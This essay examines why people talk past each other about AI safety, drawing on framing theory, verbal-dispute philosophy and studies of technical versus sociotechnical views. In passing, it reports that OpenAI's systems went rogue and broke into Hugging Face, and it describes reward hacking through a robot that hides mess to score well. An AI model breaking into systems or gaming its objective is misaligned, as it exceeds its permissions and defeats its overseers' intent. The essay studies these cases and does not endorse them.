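# Why people disagree about what AI safety is, and how a shared frame of reference might be built

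## The claim that people are having two different conversations

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing harm. The harms range from bad medical advice and lost jobs to human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The risk of these last two is called existential risk. The people who work on AI safety include engineers, civil servants, executives, philosophers and campaigners. Much of the engineering is called alignment, which means getting an AI system to act as its developers or users intend, or in line with human values. People who say they favour AI safety often cannot agree on what would count as more of it, and one explanation is that they are discussing different things.

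Appraise's *AI Safety* (2024) states that explanation plainly. Appraise is a British network of people who work in public affairs, advising organisations on how to deal with government and public opinion. It published the research in May 2024, as governments met in Seoul for the second international AI Safety Summit, and based it on interviews with nine experts from Parliament, business, academia, civil society and the media. All nine thought some kind of action was necessary, but beyond that the discussion split into two conversations. One was technical, about policy and regulation, and the other was philosophical, about what relationship people want between companies and society. The philosophical conversation drew in much older disputes over industrial relations, inequality and the climate.

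Suppose an official proposes that AI companies test their models before release. A listener who worries that a handful of firms will end up owning the economy finds nothing in the proposal to accept or refuse, because the tests would not change who owns what. Appraise concluded that a policy answer cannot address a philosophical question. When people try to make it do so, the conversation breaks down, the status quo continues by default, and the participants leave resentful. Appraise therefore listed a common frame of reference among the conditions for a constructive debate.

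Nine interviews in one country can show that such a split exists, but not how common it is or whether it is the reason policy talks fail. Appraise's two founders, Aidan Muller and James Boyd-Wallis, each run a communications firm, Boyd-Wallis has clients who develop AI products, and the network supports what it calls a vibrant AI sector in the UK. They frame arguments for a living, and they concluded that the problem with AI safety was how it is framed. They may well be right, having watched many policy debates from the inside, but the claim needs support from people in other lines of work.

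### The factions in 2026

Two years later the argument had moved from summits to the centre of American politics. The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, from September 2026, sorts the main figures by how fast they want AI to develop. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had just called for a global slowdown in a 3,800-word essay. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in mid-2025 was describing progress as gradual and manageable, came to agree with Amodei after OpenAI's own systems went rogue and broke into another AI company, Hugging Face. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took a middle position, supporting the call but saying the details still needed work. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, opposed them. Trump also rejected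 the executives' calls. Party membership predicts little about who wants regulation, since both the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and the conservative senator Josh Hawley do. *Doomers and boosters*, a guide published the same month by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard, groups people in much the same way, into "doomers", "accelerationists" and a cautious middle. It also reports the accusation of regulatory capture, that the doomers are a front for companies hoping to use rules to crush their rivals.

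Both maps run from slow to fast, so they have no obvious place for someone who worries about deepfakes or about who will own the machines. An earlier essay, Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, included both people alarmed by present-day chatbots and fake videos and people who feared the far future. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) divides the field into an AI-ethics community, which studies immediate impacts, and an AI-safety community, which studies existential threats. It treats alignment sometimes as a third camp and sometimes as a branch of either community. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) rejects the two-camp picture altogether.

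A single organisation can also take part in both conversations. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) contrasts a "safety paradigm", in which AI development should slow down under global governance, with a "race narrative", in which American companies should stay ahead. It gives Anthropic as an example, because international control of AI would need China's cooperation, yet Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. The Internet Governance Project finds it hard to imagine a more incoherent position. That seems too strong, since a government might withhold chips to have something to bargain with. But the two demands do rest on different views of China, as a partner in governing AI and as an opponent in the race to build it.

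### Frames, and disputes that facts do not settle

Social scientists call such a picture a frame, a term that goes back to the sociologist Erving Goffman's *Frame Analysis* (1974). *Between representation and narration* (Braun) explains that, for Goffman, a frame lets people in the middle of an activity answer the question of what is going on. A passer-by who sees two boys rolling on the ground, for example, has to settle whether they are fighting or playing before any detail of the scene means much. Goffman was writing about everyday encounters. Policy scholars applied the idea to longer and larger quarrels, where a frame is a set of assumptions that determines what the problem is, what counts as evidence and what would count as a solution. *Frames* (Turnhout, Tuinstra and Halffman, 2019) stresses the role of frames in determining what counts as evidence, since identifying what is at stake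 shows which facts are relevant.

The policy version draws most on Donald Schön and Martin Rein's 1994 book *Frame Reflection*. One of their examples, according to Braun, is a neighbourhood undergoing redevelopment. Some people tell its story as "urban renewal" and others as "gentrification". The events may be the same, but the problem, the culprit and the remedy differ, and a survey of how many buildings the city has repaired will not move anyone from one story to the other.

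Schön and Rein separated two kinds of dispute on this basis. In an ordinary disagreement, the parties share a frame, so they know what evidence would settle the matter. In a policy controversy, such as those over abortion and welfare, they do not share one, and the facts cannot settle the dispute because each side's frame determines which facts matter. Laetus in Praesens' *Challenges to Comprehension Implied by the Logo*, a web essay that summarises Schön's argument, includes a stronger version, in which people sufficiently attached to a frame can fit any evidence into it. In an earlier chapter, *Frame-reflective policy discourse*, Rein and Schon (1991) noted that elections, power grabs or bargaining may settle such controversies for a time, but that they tend to come back in a new form. They added that the participants disagree about the nature of their disagreement as well as about its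 subject. This describes AI safety rather well, since one party thinks the other has misjudged a probability, while the other thinks the first has changed the subject.

A Dutch inquiry shows how facts can fail to settle a dispute of this kind. *Building Bridges Across Frames*, by Scholten and Van Nispen, examines a parliamentary committee that set out in the early 2000s to discover why Dutch policy for integrating immigrants had failed. The committee commissioned a review of existing research, which found that the policy had been relatively successful, especially in education and work. The committee then reported that integration had been a total or partial success, though it credited the people involved more than the policy. Leading politicians rejected this. By then they cared about culture and religion, while the committee had looked at schools and jobs. Parliament adopted many of the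 committee's practical recommendations but rejected its main conclusion.

Scholten and Van Nispen blame the design of the inquiry, because the committee answered a technical question within one frame while the dispute was over which frame to use. But critics also accused the research institute of having helped to make the policy it was judging, and that suspicion could have led people to reject the report even if they agreed on what integration meant.

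Schön and Rein's proposed remedy was frame reflection, in which the parties make their own frames explicit, examine them critically and try to see the situation from the other side. Braun makes the serious objection that Schön and Rein treat resolving conflict as a good thing and pay less attention to who holds power during the reflection. A settlement can leave an unequal arrangement in place and make its critics part of it.

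### Five things people can disagree about

The claim that people are having two different conversations is therefore too general to act on. People who seem to be talking past each other may differ over words, facts, values, frames or interests, and each of these calls for a different response.

In the simplest case, people use the same word to mean different things. Two people argue over whether a chatbot is safe, but one means that it will not explain how to make a bomb and the other means that it will not put translators out of work. If they replace the word "safe" with what they each mean, they may find that they don't disagree.

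Facts, as used here, include forecasts and beliefs about what causes what. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025, revised September 2026) compares the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. One pair is the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks people overstate the catastrophic risks of AI, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether the world could recover from a serious failure.

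A second pair in the study disagrees about values. Eugenia Kuyda, who builds AI companions, argued that talking with them reduces loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman objected that human company is better, and that relief from an artificial partner may not be the good that anyone was trying to measure. He did not dispute the measurements, so more data on loneliness would not resolve their disagreement.

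Frames are harder to spot because they already include claims about facts and values. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are unusually open about theirs in *AI as Normal Technology*. They use the sentence "AI is normal technology" to describe present AI, predict its future and prescribe how to treat it. Electricity and the internet are also normal in their sense. They contrast this view with treating AI as something like a separate species. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), which applies framing theory to AI, similarly lists "tool versus agent" among the field's standing debates. Two people can accept every line of the incident log from the Hugging Face break-in and still interpret it differently. Someone who sees AI as normal technology would see a security failure in a product, to be fixed with better security, while someone who sees AI as an agent would see an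 early sign that people are losing control of it.

Interests are what people stand to gain or lose. Huang and Amodei have clashed in public over export controls on chips. Even if they agreed on every fact about China and every value at stake, Nvidia would still lose customers under a ban.

Real disputes usually mix these. Altman and the investor Ray Dalio, a third pair in the podcast study, both expect AI to eliminate jobs. They disagree about two questions of fact, whether the gains will spread and whether displaced workers will recover without help. They also disagree about a moral question, whether people harmed by a change that benefits people on average are owed anything. Rein and Schön would go further and say that no dispute of this type can be cleanly separated into parts, since a frame binds facts, values, theories and interests together. That is a good reason not to treat the five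 as separate categories. They work better as questions to ask about a dispute, especially what would have to change for it to end.

### How often opponents contradict each other

Koçak and colleagues also produced figures directly relevant to Appraise's claim, although they were not testing it. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions about AI, and the premises behind each one, from podcast episodes released between 2018 and March 2026. They then matched optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones on the same topic and asked whether one person could consistently hold both.

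| Topic | Pairs compared | Pairs that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | 9,182 | 82.0% |
| Jobs | 2,358 | 36.9% |
| Human relationships | 1,030 | 25.7% |

On existential risk, then, these optimists and pessimists are mostly having one conversation. Koçak and colleagues traced each contradiction to its roots, the differences that do not depend on any other difference. Of these roots, 40.1% were about causes, 25.7% about forecasts, 19.0% about present facts and 11.1% about values. On jobs and relationships, most of the supposed opponents do not contradict each other. Some of these cases are harmless, since AI can make a country richer while most of the money goes to a few people, and two speakers may both know this. But the same lack of contradiction would appear if the speakers were talking past each other.

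Another of their results helps to explain why the speakers might not notice. The speakers most often left unsaid the premises that were most likely to differ in kind from a listener's. They stated about nine in ten of their factual premises aloud, but left out 42.5% of their value premises and 39.7% of their definitions, which the models had to infer from the rest of the argument.

Language models coded these arguments, which come from podcast guests who were mostly talking to an interviewer, not to each other. A more important limitation is that the arguments were matched by topic, so the data never pairs a guest who would answer a question about extinction by talking about monopoly with a guest who wanted to talk about extinction. Appraise is about that kind of exchange.

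## The technical and the philosophical reading of AI safety

Someone who answers a question about extinction by talking about monopoly may disagree with the questioner about what kind of problem AI safety is, rather than be dodging the question. Appraise's two conversations rest on two readings of AI safety, a technical one about how AI systems behave and how to test and regulate them, and a philosophical one about values, power and what kind of society people want. Both have careful defenders, many of whom know the other reading well and think it misdirects effort.

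### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

The technical reading grew partly out of philosophy. In the 2000s and early 2010s, many of the people who worried most about AI worked outside machine learning, the branch of computing in which systems learn from data rather than follow hand-written rules. Two of the most influential were Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. They imagined a machine far more capable than any human, with a goal slightly different from the one its makers intended. In Bostrom's best-known example, a machine with the goal of making paperclips turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips.

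Yudkowsky distinguished two ways an AI's makers might fail. They might give it a bad goal, which he called philosophical failure, or wrongly assume that it would keep working in untested conditions, which he called technical failure. He illustrated technical failure with a story, probably apocryphal, about a program that was trained to find tanks in photographs but learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

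Long before he ran Anthropic, Dario Amodei read both writers and found them thought-provoking. But he told Conn (2016), in the podcast interview *Transcript*, that he thought machine learning researchers should for now stick to systems that people were already building or soon would. He had already seen such systems fail. A speech recogniser trained on clear American speech did very well on similar speech but terribly on foreign accents or background noise. Google's photo software had labelled people of colour as gorillas. Amodei wanted a middle ground between the arguments about the far future and a scattered technical literature on particular faults.

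*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) focused on accidents rather than superintelligence. It defined an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, but the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the announcement on Google's research blog, Olah (2016) described most earlier discussion as hypothetical and speculative, and called for grounding it in real machine learning research.

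Amodei and colleagues then asked where in the design process accidents start, and arrived at five research problems, which they illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Some accidents start with the objective, the score that a learning system works to increase. A negative side effect is harm that the objective doesn't account for, as when a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase in its path. In reward hacking, the system finds an easy way to score well that defeats the purpose of the objective. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can switch off its camera or throw a cloth over the mess.

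Other accidents happen because people can't check a system's behaviour often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones. It could get this right by asking somebody about every object it picks up, but that would take too much of people's time. The problem of scalable oversight is how to train the robot on a few human answers so that it handles the remaining objects as people would want.

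A system with a good objective can also cause harm while it is still learning, which is the problem of safe exploration. A robot has to experiment to learn to mop, for example, but it must never put a wet mop in an electrical socket. And a robot that has learned to clean offices may be dangerous on a factory floor, just as the speech recogniser failed on accents. Amodei and colleagues call this problem robustness to distributional shift. They wanted systems that work in unfamiliar conditions or at least reliably signal that their answers are uncertain.

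Some of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) come from earlier philosophical work. The paperclip machine is an example of a negative side effect on a planetary scale. Reward hacking generalises wireheading, earlier writers' term for a machine taking control of its own reward signal. The 2016 paper put these problems in a form that let one person propose a solution and another find the fault in it.

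Side effects are a good example. The simplest remedy is to penalise the robot for changing things, using the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state of the room, $s_i$, and its state when the robot started, $s_0$. But a colleague who moves a chair also increases that distance, so the robot would have a reason to stop her. A better penalty compares what happens under the robot's plan with what would have happened if it had done nothing. But "nothing" is hard to define when the robot is halfway across the room with a heavy box. A third idea is to limit the robot's influence over its surroundings, using a quantity from information theory called empowerment, which measures how precisely the robot's choice of action determines what happens next. But a button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or not.

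Amodei and colleagues pointed out all of these faults themselves. Someone who holds the technical reading would count that as progress, because a vague worry about machines that ignore what people care about had become a formula with a known defect that the next researcher could start from.

Near the end, they listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related topics of "both urgency and great promise" that they had left to other work. Later agendas included some of these topics. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a 2022 survey by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that added the monitoring of systems and the safety of the setting in which people use them. The technical reading also doesn't require believing that AI might kill everyone. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, by a co-author of a review of 383 papers, argues that talk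 of extinction draws attention away from the engineers who are already repairing brittle systems.

### Why a narrow question helps

By 2025, "AI safety" covered much more than accidents. The International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts wrote for governments, also included the use of AI for "nefarious purposes". In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) proposed separating safety from security. They define AI safety as the property of avoiding unintended harm to individuals, environments or institutions, despite uncertainty about inputs, goals, training data or conditions of use, and AI security as the property of withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

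They explain the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. To catch accidental errors, the sender attaches a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, and the receiver repeats the calculation to see whether the numbers match. An enemy can change the message and calculate a new checksum, so guarding against one takes a different precaution, a number calculated with a secret key, even though the damage may look the same in both cases.

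AI systems can likewise have either property without the other. A self-driving car may drive well but be easy to hack, and a medical system may keep its records secure but give biased advice. Lin and colleagues accept that the two problems overlap, since a hacker who takes over the car can crash it. They still think the distinction helps governments, which can require testing before release to deal with accidents, and can require cybersecurity standards and incident response plans to deal with attacks.

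Enforcement may be the best argument for narrowing the question. An inspector can find out whether a company ran a test, and a court can decide whether the company lied about the result. Neither can determine whether a product contributes to a good society until somebody has turned that phrase into requirements. On the technical reading, the work consists of writing those requirements. Amodei and colleagues cited aviation as a precedent because researchers there had formally verified an entire aircraft collision-avoidance system, meaning they had proved mathematically that it meets its specification. Amodei and colleagues did not expect to do the same for modern machine learning, where such proofs are often out of reach, but the example shows how much people can establish when a question is well specified.

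Some people who worry about existential risk also prefer precise terms. Anthony Aguirre runs the Future of Life Institute, a charity long concerned with existential risk. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) reports his view that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes, and people worried about open-source models should talk about those.

Harm that comes from a product working just as its owner wants does not fit these definitions very well, though. Amodei and colleagues define an accident as something the designer did not expect. Lin and colleagues have one category for harm that nobody intended and another for harm that an attacker intended.

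### Safety for whom?

The philosophical reading starts with harms like the one US vice-president Kamala Harris described during the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023. She spoke of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked whether that was not existential for her. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) interprets the remark as a challenge to the summit's whole approach and sums it up as "safety for whom?"

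People who fear extinction would say that AI should be safe for everyone. Wang sees why asking "safe for whom?" may seem irrelevant to them, but suspects that saying "everyone" leaves a choice about whom to consider unstated. A logician may write that a subject S knows a proposition p without treating S as anyone in particular, and feminist critics have asked who S is. Similarly, someone who tests an AI system for harm to "users" has some user in mind, even if they haven't thought about it. Wang's example is a hiring algorithm that discriminates against women and racial minorities. It can do so without malfunctioning or being attacked, and it may still look beneficial for applicants in general.

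Two American legal texts treat AI safety differently. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treats discrimination and bias as safety issues. California's bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt mainly with mass casualties and very large financial losses. Wang observes that a model could satisfy either text and fail the other.

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House science office, had made the general argument in *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023. They noted that the big AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in AI safety while cutting their "trust and safety" teams, which deal with harm from existing products. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on the most advanced models. Lazar and Nelson thought governments and companies were setting priorities around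 a technical agenda that could not answer the critical questions, and that only a sociotechnical approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI, present or future.

"Sociotechnical" here means studying a machine together with the people and institutions that build, sell and use it. The article, in the passage Albergotti quotes, argues for this approach because people have used unchecked digital technologies to pursue power and profit at the expense of rights, justice and democracy. Safety therefore has to cover risks to those as well. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) reports a further reason, which Lazar gave at a Stanford meeting later that year. He argued that "safety" is a normative goal, a claim about what ought to happen, and that setting such a goal well requires understanding incentives and power as thoroughly as the technology.

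Car safety is the favourite analogy on this side. In *A shrinking path to safety*, a 2023 essay from the Edinburgh Futures Institute, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the design researcher Ewa Luger ask whether engineers alone could design a safe car. They write that engineers built seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, assuming that whatever protected men would protect everyone, and that the resulting cars killed women at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, the fingertip devices that measure oxygen in the blood, had a similar flaw. During the Covid pandemic they routinely missed dangerously low levels in patients with darker skin.

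Vallor and Luger give no figures, and their example is less one-sided than they suggest, since a technical reader could fairly point out that the remedy for a male crash-test dummy, a female one, is itself technical. But somebody had to notice that female bodies were missing from the tests before anyone could build the new dummy, and more crashes with the old one would not have revealed this.

Their remaining questions are harder to turn into a test. The summit's organisers wanted to stop bad actors from causing "significant" harm and to keep advanced AI in line with "our values and intentions". Vallor and Luger ask who decides what is significant, and whose values those are. They also ask whether safety should come first, and cite Rousseau's remark that people can live tranquilly in dungeons. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, makes a related complaint about Harris's speech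 on the day the summit opened. The speech covered threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity, but it still tied policy to "safe AI", a label that can obscure surveillance and workers' power.

### The system around the model

Some of the strongest support for the philosophical reading comes from an engineer, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology. Dobbe writes from the standpoint of system safety, a discipline that has dealt with accidents in software-controlled systems for decades. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) replied to the International AI Safety Report a week after the report came out. The report listed some broad risks, including job losses and market concentration, but focused on technical remedies. It defined safety as avoiding harmful outputs, and a system as one or more models plus components such as interfaces and content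 filters. Dobbe objects that this definition of a system leaves out people. It therefore also leaves out much of what goes wrong, and remedies such as staff training, working procedures and outright bans.

Dobbe takes his central point from the engineer Nancy Leveson, who warned against confusing safety with reliability. An accurate facial recognition system is reliable, but it is very dangerous when someone uses it to persecute a minority. A weather model can often be wrong without endangering an aircraft, because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes. Reliability is a property of a component, so an engineer can measure it in the model alone, whereas safety depends on everything the component works with.

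Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, applied three of the five problems from 2016 to real failures. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software had not identified her and the safety driver was looking at a phone. In the technical vocabulary, this looks like a car with no provision for an absent supervisor, but Uber did have one, since managers could check their drivers' behaviour afterwards. They rarely did, and federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash two years earlier, the driver could have overridden the autopilot at any time, but had come to rely on it too heavily to react.

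In the third failure, which unfolded more slowly, a cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million on an adviser built with IBM's Watson. Privacy law prevented the system from using patients' records, so it learned from official guidelines and published studies. When a new drug changed the treatment of lung cancer, the evidence came from 55 patients. Only four of them had lung cancer, which was too few to change Watson's recommendations. In these examples, an investigator who looked only at the software would have missed much of what happened. But Raji and Dobbe chose them to find the limits of a vocabulary, so the examples cannot show how often organisations are to blame.

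Dobbe is harsher about today's chatbots. The main limit on software is how much its designers can understand, not the strength of a material like the steel in a bridge. Designers tend to keep adding functions and to patch each fault with more software, which Leveson called the curse of flexibility. Dobbe considers generative AI the extreme case. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, because nobody can judge whether a system is safe without knowing where people will use it, and a general-purpose system has no particular place of use. Where lives depend on the result, he would often choose something simpler. He has the same doubt about the European Union's AI Act, because its enforceable articles rely on product-safety standards, which examine the product rather than where people use it.

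Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026) describes an hour-long session on this view at an international summit, the AI Impact Summit held in India that February. Virginia Dignum, who chairs a policy council of the main association of computer scientists, said that alignment and testing matter, but that the institutions, economy and politics around a system also help determine whether it does harm. Lourino Chemane, who leads the work on Mozambique's national AI strategy, described safety as protecting people as well as systems. For Mozambique this includes rules on data centres and cloud computing, because a country that does not control its infrastructure has little control over what runs on it. The computer scientist Wendy Hall complained that nearly all the leaders and executives who had spoken the day before were men. The researcher Jibu Elias talked about the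 groundwater that Indian data centres use and the tribal languages that the major models do not cover. Testing a model would probably reveal the gap in languages but none of the other problems the speakers raised.

### A companion that passes every test

Suppose the firm behind a companionship app has done everything the technical reading asks. It does not reward the model for long conversations, because flattery is the easiest way to prolong them. It penalises replies that steer users away from their friends. Psychologists rate a sample of conversations, and a second model learns from their ratings to judge the millions they don't read. The firm tests new versions on simulated users before releasing them to real ones, and the tests cover teenage users, slang and a dozen languages. A separate team has tried and failed to trick the app into revealing other people's secrets. The firm has dealt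 with all five problems from 2016, as well as security.

A user asks the app how to get out of debt quickly. Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) studied questions like this in *Safe for Whom?*, though with general chatbots. They wrote questions about health and money based on Reddit posts and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models at the time. Another language model graded each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), first for a generic user and then with a description of a particular person. Health care and finance professionals wrote the descriptions, which ranged from people with few difficulties to people with several at once, such as low income, isolation and chronic illness.

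For the generic user, the answers scored about 5, which counts as safe. For people with few difficulties, that score was accurate or slightly too harsh. For the most vulnerable people, the same answers scored about 3, or somewhat unsafe. Kempermann and colleagues then tested whether users could close this gap by saying more about themselves. They added up to five personal details to each question, choosing either the details users said they would mention or the ones professionals considered most important. Neither choice fully closed the gap.

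The size of the drop is uncertain, because a language model did all the grading and the study did not check its grades against human experts on a large scale. But scores fell for all three chatbots and for both subjects. Newer models may give better answers, but a grader who knows nothing about the user still could not tell whether they do.

Both readings can use this result. On the technical reading, the firm had a poor test and should add vulnerable people to it, which is roughly what Kempermann and colleagues recommend. On the philosophical reading, the generic user, like the male crash-test dummy, stands in for people it doesn't represent. The two sides could agree to add vulnerable people to the test, even if they disagreed about who should have seen the need earlier.

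Suppose the firm takes that step and the app passes again. The main technical question left is whether the results hold up as the model and its users change. Most of the philosophical questions are still open, and a better score would not answer them. Should a company own the most private conversations of lonely people, and what happens to those people if it doubles the price or shuts the service down? Did a town close its day centre because the app was cheaper, and did anyone consult the people who used to go there? Raji and Dobbe would ask about the workers who labelled the training data, since such work is often badly paid and sometimes disturbing. Andrew Huberman's doubt about AI companions also falls under the philosophical reading.

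But the philosophical reading also leaves a lot out. An engineer cannot learn from it what the app should reply when a user mentions suicide, or how to find out whether an update made the replies worse. Even if the users owned the firm, elected its board and had voted for all its policies, they could still release a companion that encourages people to harm themselves, and they would need the technical tests to find out whether they had.

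### Objections and replies

The most serious complaint about the philosophical reading is that it makes AI safety a subject that concerns everyone but that nobody is responsible for. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that preventing AI from killing everyone and making sure that banks' AI systems give fair loans are different projects that need different names, because people should think about them differently. Albergotti compares AI safety with the US agency for workplace safety, which would be worse at preventing injuries at work if it also had to deal with discrimination, retrain redundant workers, check the safety of every product and cut carbon emissions. He also worries that measures against bioweapons could lose political support if they share a label with disputes over diversity in AI-generated pictures.

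Nelson replies to Albergotti that the broad meaning came first. By her account, academic researchers and companies' trust and safety teams had always used it, and the British government tried to narrow it in 2023. This history is only partly convincing. Albergotti reports that for most of the previous decade the phrase was mainly used by a small group worried about catastrophe, and in 2016 Amodei and colleagues had put fairness and policy under headings separate from safety. Nelson is more convincing when she points out that politicians in both American parties are concerned about teenagers' mental health, fraud against old people and the surveillance of workers, which makes the broad agenda less divisive than Albergotti fears.

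The comparison with workplace safety also has a weakness that neither of them mentions. That agency can concentrate on injuries because other public bodies have the power to act on discrimination and pollution. A narrow definition of AI safety would do little harm if somebody with similar power were responsible for AI's other harms. So the disagreement is partly about whether anybody has that responsibility, and people can investigate this country by country without settling what "safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers the opposite course of counting any research that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety.

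A practical version of the same complaint is that a general-purpose model has countless kinds of users, so a developer who had to show it was safe for each of them would never release anything. Dobbe might welcome that result in a hospital. At the 2026 session, Sara Hooker, co-founder of Adaption Labs, suggested more mildly that since every system involves trade-offs, developers should stop making universal claims about safety and report which languages they covered, what they tested and what they did not. An inspector could check such a report, and it would at least partly answer the question "safety for whom?"

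The main objection to the technical reading, in turn, is that a test reflects the goals of whoever designed it, even though the result looks neutral. Casper, in *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, calls it a pervasive mistake to confuse alignment with safety. An AI system that does exactly what its owner intends is well aligned in one common sense of the word, but it is still dangerous if the owner intends to track down dissidents.

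Yannis Ioannidis, the president of Dignum's association, offered a defence at the same session. He separated the safety of AI from the safety of its use, and said that the technology itself raises no social issue. Governments could regulate the data that goes in and the applications that come out, and leave researchers free to work on the part in between. This would let both conversations continue without interfering with each other. But a modern model gets most of its behaviour from its data and from the people who rate its answers, so the exemption would cover little of the technology.

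A better defence comes from the mathematics of the technical reading. At the Stanford workshop, the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell discussed a theorem he had proved with Simon Zhuang. Suppose someone cares about several independent things, but can only tell a machine to maximise a measure that covers some of them. Under mild assumptions, the machine will eventually make that person arbitrarily badly off, because it keeps improving what the measure includes by taking resources from what it omits. The vase and the box are a small example.

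Hadfield-Menell then kept the same proof but interpreted each of the independent things as mattering to a different person. Under this interpretation, the theorem implies that anyone whose concern the designers leave out will end up worse off, rather than just missing the benefits. A standard argument for taking technical AI safety seriously thus becomes an argument for including the people the field has ignored.

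Some participants doubted how well the theorem applies to real systems. If the things people care about are connected, so that improving one tends to improve another, the machine may not have to sacrifice anybody. Elsewhere at the workshop, participants worried about formalising ideas too early. They thought researchers had already done this to intersectionality, the idea that disadvantages such as those linked to race and sex combine into something different from their sum, and had ended up with a thin version that misses much of the harm. Even if the theorem applies, it gives engineers a reason to find out whom the objective leaves out, but no way to decide how much each person's concerns should count once they are included.

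## Whether the two sides mean different things by the same words

Both readings rely on the word "safe". If people disagreed only about what that word means, they could end the dispute by agreeing on a definition or by using a separate word for each meaning.

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers sets out a way to check whether two sides mean different things by the same words. He starts with an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and onlookers argue about whether he has gone round the squirrel. The answer is yes if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of the squirrel, but no if it means passing in front of it, then beside it, then behind it, because the squirrel faces him the whole time. The onlookers agree on how the man and the squirrel moved, so they have nothing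 left to argue about once they separate the two senses.

On this account, a dispute over a sentence is verbal when it arises entirely from a disagreement about what some expression in the sentence means, and partly verbal when the parties also disagree about something else. Since people often can't say what they mean by a word, Chalmers recommends that the parties stop using it and its obvious synonyms. They then look for a sentence in their remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, they had a real disagreement; otherwise, the dispute was probably verbal. For example, people who argue over whether O. J. Simpson was a murderer can drop "murderer" and still argue over whether he attacked his ex-wife with a knife, but people who argue over whether Pluto is a planet may find that they have no disagreement left about the solar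 system once they drop "planet".

Suppose a housing department is deciding whether to let an AI model rank applications for public housing. An engineer who tested the model says it is safe, and a tenants' adviser says it isn't. Someone asks them both to explain their view without using the words "safe", "dangerous" or "harmful". The engineer now says the model followed the department's instructions in every test and refused to help with crimes. The adviser says it ranks people with irregular work lower, and that nobody can tell an applicant why.

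Each may accept everything the other said, in which case they agree about the model and were only using "safe" for different things. Or the engineer may deny that irregular workers get a lower rank, which the department can check by running old applications through the model. Or they may agree on all of these facts but still disagree about what to do, in a way no further test of the model would settle, because the adviser wants the department to wait until it can explain the rankings and the engineer thinks applicants have waited long enough. All three versions begin with the same exchange, which is why Chalmers says that a sentence is never verbal in itself. Whether a dispute over the sentence is verbal depends on what else the two people believe.

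The method also works on "existential", which Kamala Harris used in her question about the woman and the deepfake photographs. According to *Views on AI aren't binary*, people who worry about losing control of AI use "existential" for the risk of human extinction, while people who work on present harms also use it for threats to the existence of particular people or communities. If both sides avoid the word, someone who fears extinction can accept that the photographs might ruin the woman's life, and Harris need not deny that AI might one day kill everyone. They may still disagree about how much of a summit each subject deserves, so the dispute was only partly verbal.

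People can also agree only in words. The engineer and the adviser could both sign a statement that the department should use only safe AI, then disagree the first time the department had to choose a system. Hardly anyone opposes safe AI, but people may agree about it less than they appear to.

Among people who do contradict each other, though, definitions don't seem to matter much. In the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, about 96% of the roots of the contradictions were differences over facts, forecasts, causes and values. The other 4% covered everything else, including definitions.

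Chalmers's method requires a sentence that one person asserts and another denies. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts built around the meaning of a disputed sentence, including Chalmers's, miss some merely verbal disputes. In AI policy there is often no such sentence, because one party is talking about tests and the other about monopoly, so barring a word won't help them much.

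### When the word is worth fighting over

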